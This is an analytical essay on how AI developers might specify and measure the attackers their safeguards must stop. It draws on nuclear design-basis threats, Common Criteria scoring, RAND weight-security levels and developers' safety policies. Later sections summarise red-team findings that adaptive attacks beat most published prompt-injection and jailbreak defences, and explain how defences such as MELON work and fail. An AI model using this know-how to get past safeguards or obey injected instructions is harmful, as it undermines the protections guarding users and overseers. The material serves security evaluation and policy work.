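The developer should expect a breach about every four years. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one breach in any year is 1 − e^(−0.26), or about 23%. Organised groups are 600 times as likely to succeed as casual attackers, but they cause the fewest breaches because they so rarely try.

| Change to the safeguards | Casual | Skilled | Organised | Total |
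|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Halve organised groups' chance of success | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Stop organised groups completely | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Halve the chance for casual and skilled attackers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Cut the chance fivefold for casual attackers, tenfold for skilled and threefold for organised | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

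Halving the success of either casual or skilled attackers would prevent 0.05 breaches a year, compared with 0.03 for organised groups. The best single improvement is probably one that hinders both casual and skilled attackers, such as a better classifier, unless it costs much more. But even perfect protection against both would leave 0.06 breaches a year from organised groups, which is above the target, so the developer has to improve its defences against all three.

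If a developer tested only against organised groups and reduced their success rate from 30% to 15%, it would report that it had halved the danger, but the true success rate would have fallen by about a ninth.

The developer could argue that weaker attackers must do worse than stronger ones. That is reasonable, but it only implies that casual attackers succeed less than 30% of the time, which would allow up to 60 breaches a year. To prove from this test alone that total breaches were below 0.05 a year, the developer would have to hold organised groups to about one success in 4,200 attempts. The plan in the last row of the table meets the same target while letting those groups succeed one time in ten.

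Similar disagreements between measures occur in engineering systems unrelated to AI. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) ranks a set of generic designs by expected harm, by unreliability and by the worst outcome an adversary could cause, and the best design is different under each measure. The worst-case measure can also stay the same after a change that makes the system less risky overall.

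The strongest class does sometimes deserve most of the attention. The example counts all breaches as equally bad. If organised groups did ten times as much damage with a breach as the others, their weighted share would be 0.6, against 0.1 for each of the other classes. The developer should then multiply each term by its damage, as Murray and colleagues do. The ranking would also change if organised groups tried twice a year instead of once in five years. A developer that cannot estimate such a number precisely can still vary it to see whether its priorities change.

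### The AI Security Institute's safety case

The closest published method is the example safety case that AISI researchers developed with Redwood Research and other collaborators, which uses the risk formula given earlier. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the example's purpose as finding safeguard measurements for which developers can set thresholds at a given level of risk. Developers could then base a release decision on a stated number that outsiders can dispute.

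Clymer and colleagues begin with a set of harmful requests that experts judge representative of what a novice pursuing a particular harm would ask. Red team members try to get useful answers, and they can reword or split up the requests, tackle them in any order and use whatever a novice could find or buy, including jailbreaks sold online. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. This produces a curve for each tester showing how many requests they fulfilled after a given number of hours.

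Account bans need a separate test, because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer leaves accounts open but tells testers when they would have lost one and adds a time penalty. A second team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust it to account for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

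The developer combines the curves and extrapolates them to estimate *E*(*r*), the time an attacker needs to get around the safeguards for *r* requests. To apply this estimate to real attackers, the developer must argue that its testers are at least as capable and motivated as the novices. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose hiring people with a record of breaking safeguards, paying them bonuses for success, giving them no shares in the company and dropping those who perform much worse than the rest. If the argument holds, a typical novice should take longer than the testers did.

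The extra time then feeds into the risk estimate. If an attacker would make *Q* requests a day on an unprotected model, the safeguards delay request *r* from day *r*/*Q* to day *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*), and the chance of success moves with it:

*p*_with(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_without(*r*/*Q*)

In the earlier example, safeguards stretched a 20-day effort to 50 days. Suppose ten novices a year begin an attempt, 40% of them would persist for 20 days but only 10% for 50, and anyone who gets all the answers has a 5% chance of causing the harm. Ignoring those who give up earlier, the expected number of successes falls from 10 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2 a year to 10 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05. The red team measured only the delay. Experts have to estimate how many novices would try and how long they would persist, and tests of the unprotected model help estimate the chance of success.

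The last step is to subtract the baseline, which is the risk that would exist if the developer had not released the model. If novices would have succeeded 0.03 times a year anyway, the release adds 0.02. The engineering method has no such step, because building codes limit the total chance of collapse. Subtracting the baseline has the advantage of holding a developer responsible only for the danger it adds. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that when the baseline keeps shifting, the total risk can climb unnoticed while each new model looks acceptable by comparison.

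The method also leaves out most of the attackers that a design-load calculation would include. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices, and rely on experts to judge that the model could not add much risk in any other way. They measure a novice's strength by time spent, so their curve covers a range of patience, not the range from amateurs to organised groups. A developer could extend the method by estimating the number of attempts, patience and chance of success separately for each class of attacker, then adding up the results.

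Their model also assumes that an AI system affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes, which looks doubtful for cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues estimated the risk in nine scenarios from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage, and found that AI contributed through all four. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but the pattern suggests that a developer should ask whether releasing a model changes λ as well as *p*. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally better than no model.

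### Updating the estimate after release

A safeguard can fail overnight if someone publishes a jailbreak, whereas a building's strength changes slowly. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working for as long as the model is available, perhaps through a permanent bounty. Red-teamers could then spend months on attacks that would take too long to try before release. Each new result changes the curves and therefore the estimated risk.

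The developer must also measure how quickly it can repair a weakness. Red team members who find a universal jailbreak could use it to answer every request at once, but a real novice might want only three answers a day and lose the jailbreak when the developer updates its filters that night. Clymer and colleagues correct for this by updating the filters in the test after every three successes, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. If jailbreaks are too rare to give a reliable measurement, the developer can give different testers variations of one jailbreak and measure how long each keeps working.

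The three-class example shows why it matters how quickly a developer fixes a jailbreak. Suppose the developer has reached its target of 0.05 breaches a year when a published jailbreak gives casual attackers a 1% chance of success. Their 200 attempts a year would then produce two breaches a year. If the developer takes a month to fix the problem, it should expect about 0.17 extra breaches in that month, more than three years' worth at the target rate. This assumes that attacks succeed immediately, without the three-month lag in Clymer and colleagues' simulation. Their simulation also held the number of attempts constant after the jailbreak appeared, but real attackers may respond to the news. If twice as many casual attackers tried that month, the extra breaches would double.

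## Naming the attacker that safeguards must stop

A developer that doesn't know how many attackers to expect can still describe the attacker its safeguards must stop. It might specify a team of ten experienced hackers with several months and $1 million, then hire a team that fits that description and see whether it gets through. Officials who protect nuclear plants have worked roughly this way for decades. Security laboratories do something similar for smart cards, and so do some AI companies in their safety policies.

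Naming an attacker here means listing what the attacker can do. The list rarely includes an identity or nationality, because a plant's guards have to stop trained, armed people regardless of who sent them.

### Why describe an attacker instead of counting attacks

The main argument for naming the attacker is that people can act on a description even when they have no usable estimate of frequency. Righetti's estimates of how often lone attackers with substantial AI help would cause an epidemic range from once in 670 years to once in eight years, a factor of more than 80. A developer would build very different safeguards depending on which end it believed, but it can hire ten hackers to test its safeguards without settling that question.

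A description of the attacker is also easier to check than an estimate of how often attacks happen. An auditor can use invoices and work logs to check whether a red team really had ten people and $1 million, but would have very little evidence to confirm that organised groups attack once every five years. Two developers that test against the same description can compare their results.

Governments can also use descriptions of the attacker to divide responsibility for security between themselves and developers. Under a target of 0.05 breaches a year, a breach by a foreign intelligence service counts towards the total, so the developer is responsible for it. If the description instead names criminal gangs as the strongest attacker the developer must stop, the government is responsible for stopping foreign intelligence services.

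Officials can also update a description as soon as they learn something new. If police discover that an extremist group has recruited a virologist, officials can add a virologist to the description, while a rate calculated from past attacks would hardly change.

How often an attacker is likely to try still affects the choice, even if nobody writes it down. A developer that prepares for gangs but not for spies may believe that spies will seldom try, that somebody else will stop them, or that it could not stop them itself. All three beliefs lead to the same description of the attacker, so an outsider cannot tell from it which one the developer held.

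### The nuclear design basis threat

The most developed example is the design basis threat, an official description of the attackers that a protected site must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants, has had one in its rules since 1979. Plants must defend with "high assurance" against the attackers in that description.

The public part is short. eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, the current text of the rule, requires plants to prevent sabotage by well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die and know which equipment to hit. An insider may help them, by anything from passing on information to disabling alarms and joining the fight. The attackers have silenced automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents, and may come in one group or several, by land or water. The list also includes vehicle bombs, boat bombs and cyberattacks.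 A similar list covers the theft of nuclear material.

The rule does not say how many attackers there are or how large their bombs may be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced this version of the rule, says these details are in separate documents that only people with clearance and a need to know may read. The commission can revise those documents after its regular threat reviews without rewriting the rule, provided the changes stay within the rule's wording.

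The commission's staff considered tactics that potential attackers had used, discussed or trained for, rather than trying to imagine the worst possible attack, because someone can always imagine a worse one. To decide how many attackers to assume, they analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks, including a few unusually large ones. They compared the results with known attacks on guarded sites and with terrorists' training manuals, and intelligence and law enforcement agencies reviewed the work. These statistics described how many people take part when terrorists attack, so the commission could use them without estimating how often anyone would attack a nuclear plant.

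Deciding how many attackers to assume still required judgement. Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number who took part in the attacks of September 11, 2001. One government report had counted those attacks as four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had counted them as a single act by four teams. An analyst could therefore record the attackers as one group of 19 or as four groups of about five.

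The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends a similar approach to its member states. Under its guidance, a national authority identifies which groups have the motive and ability to attack, uses them to write a general description of an attacker, and adjusts it for policy reasons, such as how cautious the country wants to be. Plant operators design their security around that description, and the state remains responsible for dealing with any stronger attacker.

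#### Testing plants with mock attacks

Every American nuclear power plant must hold a mock attack at least once every three years under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's supervision. In these exercises, an outside team tries to enter the plant's vital area and damage or destroy key safety equipment (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The team can study the plant's defences and decide whether to concentrate its force or split up, so it is an adaptive attacker in the sense used for AI red teams.

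The exercises can give misleading results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, observed one in which the guards may have learned details of the planned attack beforehand and, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants*, may have performed better as a result. Even a fair exercise gives only one result every few years. A plant whose guards would lose one fight in four would still win three exercises in a row 42% of the time, so nine years of successes could hide a serious weakness. Describing the attacker makes it possible to test a defence, but showing that the defence is reliable takes many tests.

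#### Threats beyond the description

The commission left aircraft out of its description of the attacker, although about 820 of the 919 public comments on the 2007 rule called for protection against attack from the air, such as a shield of steel beams and cables around each plant. It argued that actively defending a plant against aircraft requires military weapons, which private guards cannot have, and that this job belonged to the armed forces and the agencies responsible for aviation security. It did require plants to prepare for the fires and explosions that a crash could cause. Its studies of a limited number of plants found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

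In practice, naming an attacker settles who must prepare for which attacks more clearly than who will fight them off. Several commenters wanted the rule to state exactly where a company's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The commission replied that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable". If attackers are stronger than the rule describes, it expects the guards to keep fighting, though less effectively, while state and federal authorities send whatever help they can. Responsibilities also overlap for attackers within the design basis threat. Another rule in the eCFR provides for police or other outside responders to defeat them, if the site can delay them for long enough and has set out the responders' role in advance.

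### Whether cost shapes the threat

Nuclear plant owners pay for the guards, so they have to spend more when the official threat assumes a stronger attacker. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2006 that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff had changed some of their recommendations about the threat after the industry objected to including certain weapons. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of intelligence. GAO did not conclude that this was wrong, but said the process made it appear that the commission was basing the threat on what the industry thought it could feasibly defend against. The Congressional Research Service noted that GAO had also criticized the commission for having no reviewable criteria for accepting or rejecting its staff's advice. Outsiders therefore had no good way to tell whether the changes came from intelligence analysis or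 industry objections.

A comparison between regulators supports the critics. *GAO Report*, by POGO, a campaign group that monitors the federal government, discussed two sites that make fuel for the nuclear navy. The NRC regulated these sites, but they held the same kind of weapons-usable material as sites run by the Department of Energy. POGO said they were preparing for about half as many attackers as the Department's sites were, with less lethal weapons. A thief would presumably want the material equally at either kind of site, so a difference that large is hard to explain by intelligence about thieves.

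The commission rejected the charge that it had based the threat on cost, and agreed that the law forbids it to consider economic factors when deciding what protection is adequate. The rule describes the largest force that private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat with the weapons the law allows them. The commission said that relative costs might matter, however, when it decided how plants should carry out particular requirements.

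This answers the complaint about money better than the complaint about feasibility. A real attacker has no reason to stay within what private guards can handle. If intelligence pointed to a stronger force, the commission's standard would make someone else responsible for stopping it. Such a limit can be sensible, but a description of the attacker based on it no longer shows how strong attackers are likely to be.

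After the GAO's criticism, the commission decided that its threat assessment staff should wait until a later stage of each revision to collect the industry's views. AI developers have no comparable separation. The same developer usually writes the description of the attacker, chooses the test, and decides whether it has passed.

### How the Common Criteria score an attack

The nuclear method starts with the attacker. Laboratories that use the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, start with the attack. They look for attacks that work, then score how capable someone would have to be to carry each one out. This score is the attack potential. It is the sum of points for five factors:

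| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | A day or less: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information: 0 | Critical secrets: 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access, or none needed: 0 | Access for a month or more: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of custom-built equipment: 9 |

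The easiest attack that works determines the product's rating. The standard also has seven evaluation assurance levels, which set how thoroughly a laboratory must examine a product. The higher levels require resistance to stronger attackers.

| Score of the easiest successful attack | Strongest attacker the product resists | Assurance levels with this requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | None | None |
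| 10 to 13 | Basic | 1 to 3 |
| 14 to 19 | Enhanced-basic | 4 |
| 20 to 24 | Moderate | 5 |
| 25 or more | High | 6 and 7 |

Suppose the easiest attack on a payment terminal requires an expert working for two weeks with restricted design documents, a few hours of access to the terminal and ordinary tools. The attack scores 2 for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge and 1 for opportunity, a total of 12. The terminal therefore resists a basic attacker and could qualify for level 3, but not for level 4. This rating doesn't require an estimate of how many such experts exist or how often they try.

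The same arithmetic can be applied to AI safeguards. An expert took a little over seven hours to jailbreak the stronger of the two systems that AISI compared. If the expert had no secret knowledge and used standard equipment, the jailbreak would score about 7, too low for any rating. But an AI developer can ban accounts and fix weaknesses, while a smart card's maker may never see the card again. If bans stretched the same attack over two months, the score would rise to 23, high enough for the system to be rated as resistant to a moderate attacker. A test that leaves out account bans could therefore understate an AI system's protection by several grades.

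The points also contain hidden judgements about how much one advantage is worth compared with another. An attack that takes a layman more than six months scores 19, the same as one that takes an expert two weeks and requires the maker's most closely guarded secrets. The standard treats these attacks as equally hard, but a developer worried about disgruntled employees might care far more about the second.

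### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND (2024) provided the closest thing to a shared description of the attackers who might steal model weights. It defined five classes of operation, called operational capacity categories, and a matching security level for each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the definitions unchanged, although AI tools may have changed what one hacker can do since 2024.

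| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees |
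| 4 | 100 people with varied skills and state support | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A system at security level 3 can "likely thwart" the third class of attacker, and a system at level 4 can likely thwart the fourth. Level 5, the highest, means only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most operations by the fifth class.

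RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to work out what each level requires. With their help, it scored how feasible 38 methods of stealing weights would be for each class of attacker. It generally placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against. Level 2 consists mainly of good industry practice applied everywhere. Level 3 adds protection against insiders, partly by limiting who can reach the weights and through what software. Level 4 requires building critical protections into hardware. Level 5 requires keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

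The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the fifth class of attacker. A company that meets the level 2 benchmark can therefore be fairly confident about which attackers it will stop, but at levels 4 and 5 that judgement rests on disputed opinion.

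The budgets cover a single operation and exclude the cost of building up the attacker's tools and staff. A state that has already developed a way into a common piece of software can reuse it at little cost, so the open-market price of an attack may greatly overstate what the state would spend.

Even when an evaluation names an attacker, it still needs to account for how often that attacker will try. The most capable states can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the fourth class on RAND's scale. If a company had a 90% chance of defeating each operation, it would have only a 35% chance of defeating ten out of ten. Being "likely" to defeat an operation is therefore a reasonable standard only if the attacker tries once.

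RAND does not say which attacker a company should choose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's security levels to the techniques behind AI progress, call their framework descriptive. A company picks an asset and an attacker, then looks up the security it would probably need. A company that thought thieves were more likely to target its weights than its research ideas might reasonably choose level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the ideas.

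### Which attackers developers name

AI companies' frontier safety policies set out how they will test for and limit severe harms, including which attackers their safeguards must stop. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) collected every description of an attacker in twelve developers' policies as of April 21, 2026. The table summarises Zhang's findings on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

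| Developer | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Someone with moderate skill, such as undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background; for novel weapons, teams with expert support | None |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology; a "determined actor" | A "determined actor" |
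| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
| Magic | Experts and non-experts | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | Anyone from small, low-skilled cells to well-resourced, highly skilled groups | Expert teams, as a yardstick for difficulty |
| Microsoft | People with a science education, up to PhD-level experts | Anyone from low-skilled actors to well-resourced experts |
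| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training, experts, terrorists | Actors working alone, professional hackers |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia, xAI | None | None |

Magic's cyber description is the only one that specifies all three of the attacker's education, time and money, so a tester could recruit someone to match it. Most of the others leave the tester to guess. Zhang asks what makes a person an expert, how much money counts as well-resourced, and where low skill ends and medium skill begins. The answers affect even small test choices, such as whether the attacker gets five attempts at a task or a hundred. Several of these policies promise realistic tests, but nobody can check whether a test is realistic without knowing which attacker it should imitate.

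Many of these phrases also describe the person a model might help, who is not quite the same as the person its safeguards must stop. Amazon's non-expert matters because the model could supply the knowledge this person lacks. Someone designing a safeguard test would also need to know how good the non-expert is at jailbreaking and whether they could buy a jailbreak from someone more skilled, but the description omits both.

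The distinction also matters for theft. Google DeepMind reasons in its policy that the people who would gain most from a model's help with such weapons have low to medium resources and, unlike RAND's third class of attacker, are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. This reasoning supports a lower level of security than the scale of the harm alone would suggest, but it assumes that the thief and the eventual user are the same. A more capable group could steal the weights and publish or sell them, which would give weaker groups the model.

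A vague description can still be more informative than none. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Readers could at least see which attackers worried the company and which ones it thought it had dealt with. Zhang also found that DeepSeek, MiniMax and other major developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, had mostly not published such descriptions.

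### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter must set a security goal stating which attackers its security measures are meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The developer must also take account of its models' current and expected capabilities.

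The code addresses misuse through its rules for capability testing. When testers try to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, they must at least match the skill and effort that relevant misusers could realistically bring, so the developer again needs to have a particular misuser in mind.

A signatory therefore cannot leave out attackers altogether, as four of the twelve policies in Zhang's survey did. But the code doesn't specify how many people, how much time or how much money those attackers have. One company could prepare for a lone thief with $10,000 and another for a syndicate with $1 million, and both could say they had covered outsiders who do not work for a state.

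### Six attributes for describing an attacker

Zhang proposes a common form for these descriptions, with six attributes that each have four or five tiers. The last two columns of the table give Zhang's own examples. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology, working alone over several months with access to a university laboratory. The other is a criminal group of five that wants a quick profit from hacking.

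| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Writes prompts in existing products | Makes breakthroughs in the field | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Prior knowledge of the harmful subject | None | Mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster | An institution of 100 or more | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
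| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

A label such as "moderately capable" would fit both the researcher and the criminals, but they call for different tests. The researcher already knows the biology, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps expert participants with planning. The criminals know little about their target, so testers should check whether the model quickly fills that gap.

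Zhang based some of the tiers on records of past attackers. Nearly all of the 40 terrorist plots in a study of Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the nerve gas programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. Such figures help an evaluator choose a believable budget. They are less useful for predicting who will misuse AI, since most of those attackers had no AI to use, and the evidence on the most expensive operations is limited.

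The extra detail makes attackers harder to rank. Each of RAND's classes can do everything the class below it can, so a company can say it is safe against attackers up to the third class. Zhang's tiers allow 12,500 combinations, many of which cannot be ranked against each other. The criminal group outranks the researcher on four attributes but falls behind on two. A developer that has stopped one of them cannot conclude that it would stop the other, so it would have to decide which of many profiles to test. To do that, it must again ask which attackers are likely enough to matter.

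Evaluators may also disagree about the scores. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience of AI beyond ordinary consumer products, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but the example puts the researcher in the second tier, for people who can run their own models. The difference matters in a test because a company's filters and account bans do not constrain someone who runs their own copy of a model.

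To hold developers to these descriptions, Zhang suggests that they publish full attacker profiles in their safety policies and report how their tests of each new model matched them. An independent auditor would check both the profiles and the reports and enter the results in a public register. Registering the profile before the test would stop a developer from deciding afterwards that a successful attacker was stronger than the one it had meant. California already requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, so some of the documentation exists. The auditor could confirm that a developer had tested against the attacker it named, but whether that was the right attacker would still be a matter of judgement, and the nuclear industry's critics would want to know who had made that judgement.

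## Assuming the strongest attack that access allows

A developer can also specify only the attacker's access, and not their skill, money or patience. Testers then look for the strongest attack anyone could make with that access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of access to a language model. At the lowest, the attacker sends messages and reads the replies, as an ordinary customer does. At the next, the attacker also sees the probabilities the model gives to different outputs. At the highest, the attacker has the weights and can observe the model's internal workings, as someone who stole the model could.

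### The case for assuming the worst

Every limit that a developer places on an assumed attacker is a guess about people it doesn't know. A company that tests against a hacker with $10,000 learns little about what one with $50,000 could do. Attacks can also suddenly become much easier. An expert may need weeks to find a universal jailbreak, but once it is public, someone with no expertise can copy it in a minute.

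In the early 2000s, Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues made a similar argument in *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* about a system that libraries use to preserve online journals. An attacker could hijack hundreds of thousands of computers and use them all to attack the libraries. In practice, other criminals would compete for the same computers, but the designers wrote that this was "not a comfort", because one attacker might still get them all. They assumed an attacker with a million computers for 100 hours and 100,000 computers for 100 days.

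Assuming the strongest attack can also remove the need to forecast how often attackers will try. In the hospital example, the developer had to estimate how often each class of attacker would try (λ) and how often they would succeed (*p*). If even the strongest attacker always fails, expected breaches are zero whatever λ is. But the developer still needs to estimate λ if strong attackers succeed even occasionally.

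### Kerckhoffs's principle

The idea dates back at least to 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. Only the key had to be secret, and it should be short enough to memorise and easy to change. Too many soldiers know a cipher system for it to stay secret, and replacing it may take years, whereas an army can replace a stolen key in a day.

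Nasr and colleagues measured how much secrecy helped MELON, a safeguard against prompt injections. These are instructions that an outsider hides in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it will obey them. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON treats the action as the result of hidden instructions. This works best if attackers don't know the second request. In tests with the model Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Secrecy helped a little, but most attacks succeeded despite it. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell their human red teams about every defence in the system.

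### What cryptographers can prove

Cryptographers later turned this way of thinking into mathematics. They limit how much computing the attacker can do, but not what the attacker does with it. In simplified form, a cipher is secure if

P(*A* breaks the cipher) ≤ ε(*n*) for every efficient attacker *A*

Here *n* is the length of the key in bits. An attacker is efficient if their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and ε(*n*) is a probability that shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. The words "for every" include strategies that nobody has thought of yet, so cryptographers can't test them one by one. For many systems, they instead prove that anyone who broke the cipher could also solve a mathematical problem they believe is too hard to solve in practice.

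Key length shows how much more work an attacker can face than the user. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. An attacker who had to try them one at a time, at a trillion per second, would need about 10^19 years to try them all. Adding one bit to the key doubles that time and adds almost no work for the user.

Nobody has a comparable argument for the safeguards on a language model. The possible messages are as impractical to search exhaustively as the possible keys to a cipher, but a great many messages may get past a safeguard, whereas only one key opens the cipher. In a public contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, people found 265 successful attacks on a single defence. Small changes in wording can also change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably, so a developer who has checked one message knows little about similar ones.

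Even the attacker's goal is hard to define. Evaluators have to judge whether an answer gives meaningful help with a weapon, whereas a decrypted message either matches the original or doesn't. Above all, nobody has identified a hard problem that every jailbreaker would have to solve, and developers have no equivalent of adding a bit to a cryptographic key, which doubles the work of a brute-force search. A second filter might make attacks ten times harder or barely slow them down, and developers can find out only by testing.

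Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take too much computing, but they object to counting a few days of work on rented processors as too much. A safeguard that someone can break by running a cluster for 24 hours stops only attackers who can't afford to rent one.

### Twelve defences against stronger attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Attack success rates near zero had been reported for most of the defences, but most of the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

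Seven of the defences protect AI agents from prompt injections, and the researchers tested them on the same office and travel tasks. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the test.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
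| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

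The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% under adaptive attack. StruQ, which also relies on training, and Data Sentinel, which sets a trap for injected instructions, failed in every case. Only two of the 12 were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, the subject of most misuse testing. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds protective wording to the model's instructions, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model.

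The researchers argued for giving attackers ample computing power, but many of their attacks needed few attempts. The program they used on the defences in the table could send up to 800 queries per scenario. When it succeeded, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the model. The program also had access to each filter's confidence that a message was malicious, which a real attacker might lack. For several other defences, the researchers trained an attacking model, which got 32 sessions of five attempts at each example.

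They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, without knowing which defences they faced or whether there were any, and they beat all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attacked, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario while the program had a single run. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded on 75%.

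### If everything fails the test

A test that every model fails can't help a developer decide whether to release one, and a developer that required its models to withstand every possible attack would never release anything. By late 2025, AISI's red team had broken every system it had tested. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. Anthropic's bug bounty had found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing, but that doesn't rule out finding one with more testing.

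A strict worst-case test can also miss real improvements. In one pair of contest challenges, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. The defence failed by the worst-case standard because some attacks still succeeded, but a developer who expected many casual attackers would greatly value a nearly 30-fold reduction if it held up elsewhere. It may not, since with one version of GPT-5 the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. Nasr and colleagues themselves think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

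Supporters can reply that a failed test still gives the developer some information about which defences are better, but that information is limited. PIGuard looks strongest in the table, but when the researchers used GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, attacks succeeded 49% of the time against PIGuard and 47% against Spotlighting, which had been almost useless with Gemini. The researchers also warn against comparing scores across all 12 defences, because they used different tests for different defences. As attackers get more attempts, the success rates are likely to bunch together near 100%, so the developer would have to compare how much effort each attack took.

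Worst-case testing exposes false confidence. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who had run only the fixed test would have seen what looked like perfect security and had no reason to look for the problem.

Not every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out one type, in which an agent plans all its actions before it reads any outside text, because hidden instructions could not have changed the plan in most of their scenarios. This protection is much closer to a cryptographer's guarantee, but it suits only a limited range of tasks, since an agent often has to read an email to know what to do next. It also can't stop a jailbreak, where the attacker is the person giving the agent its task.

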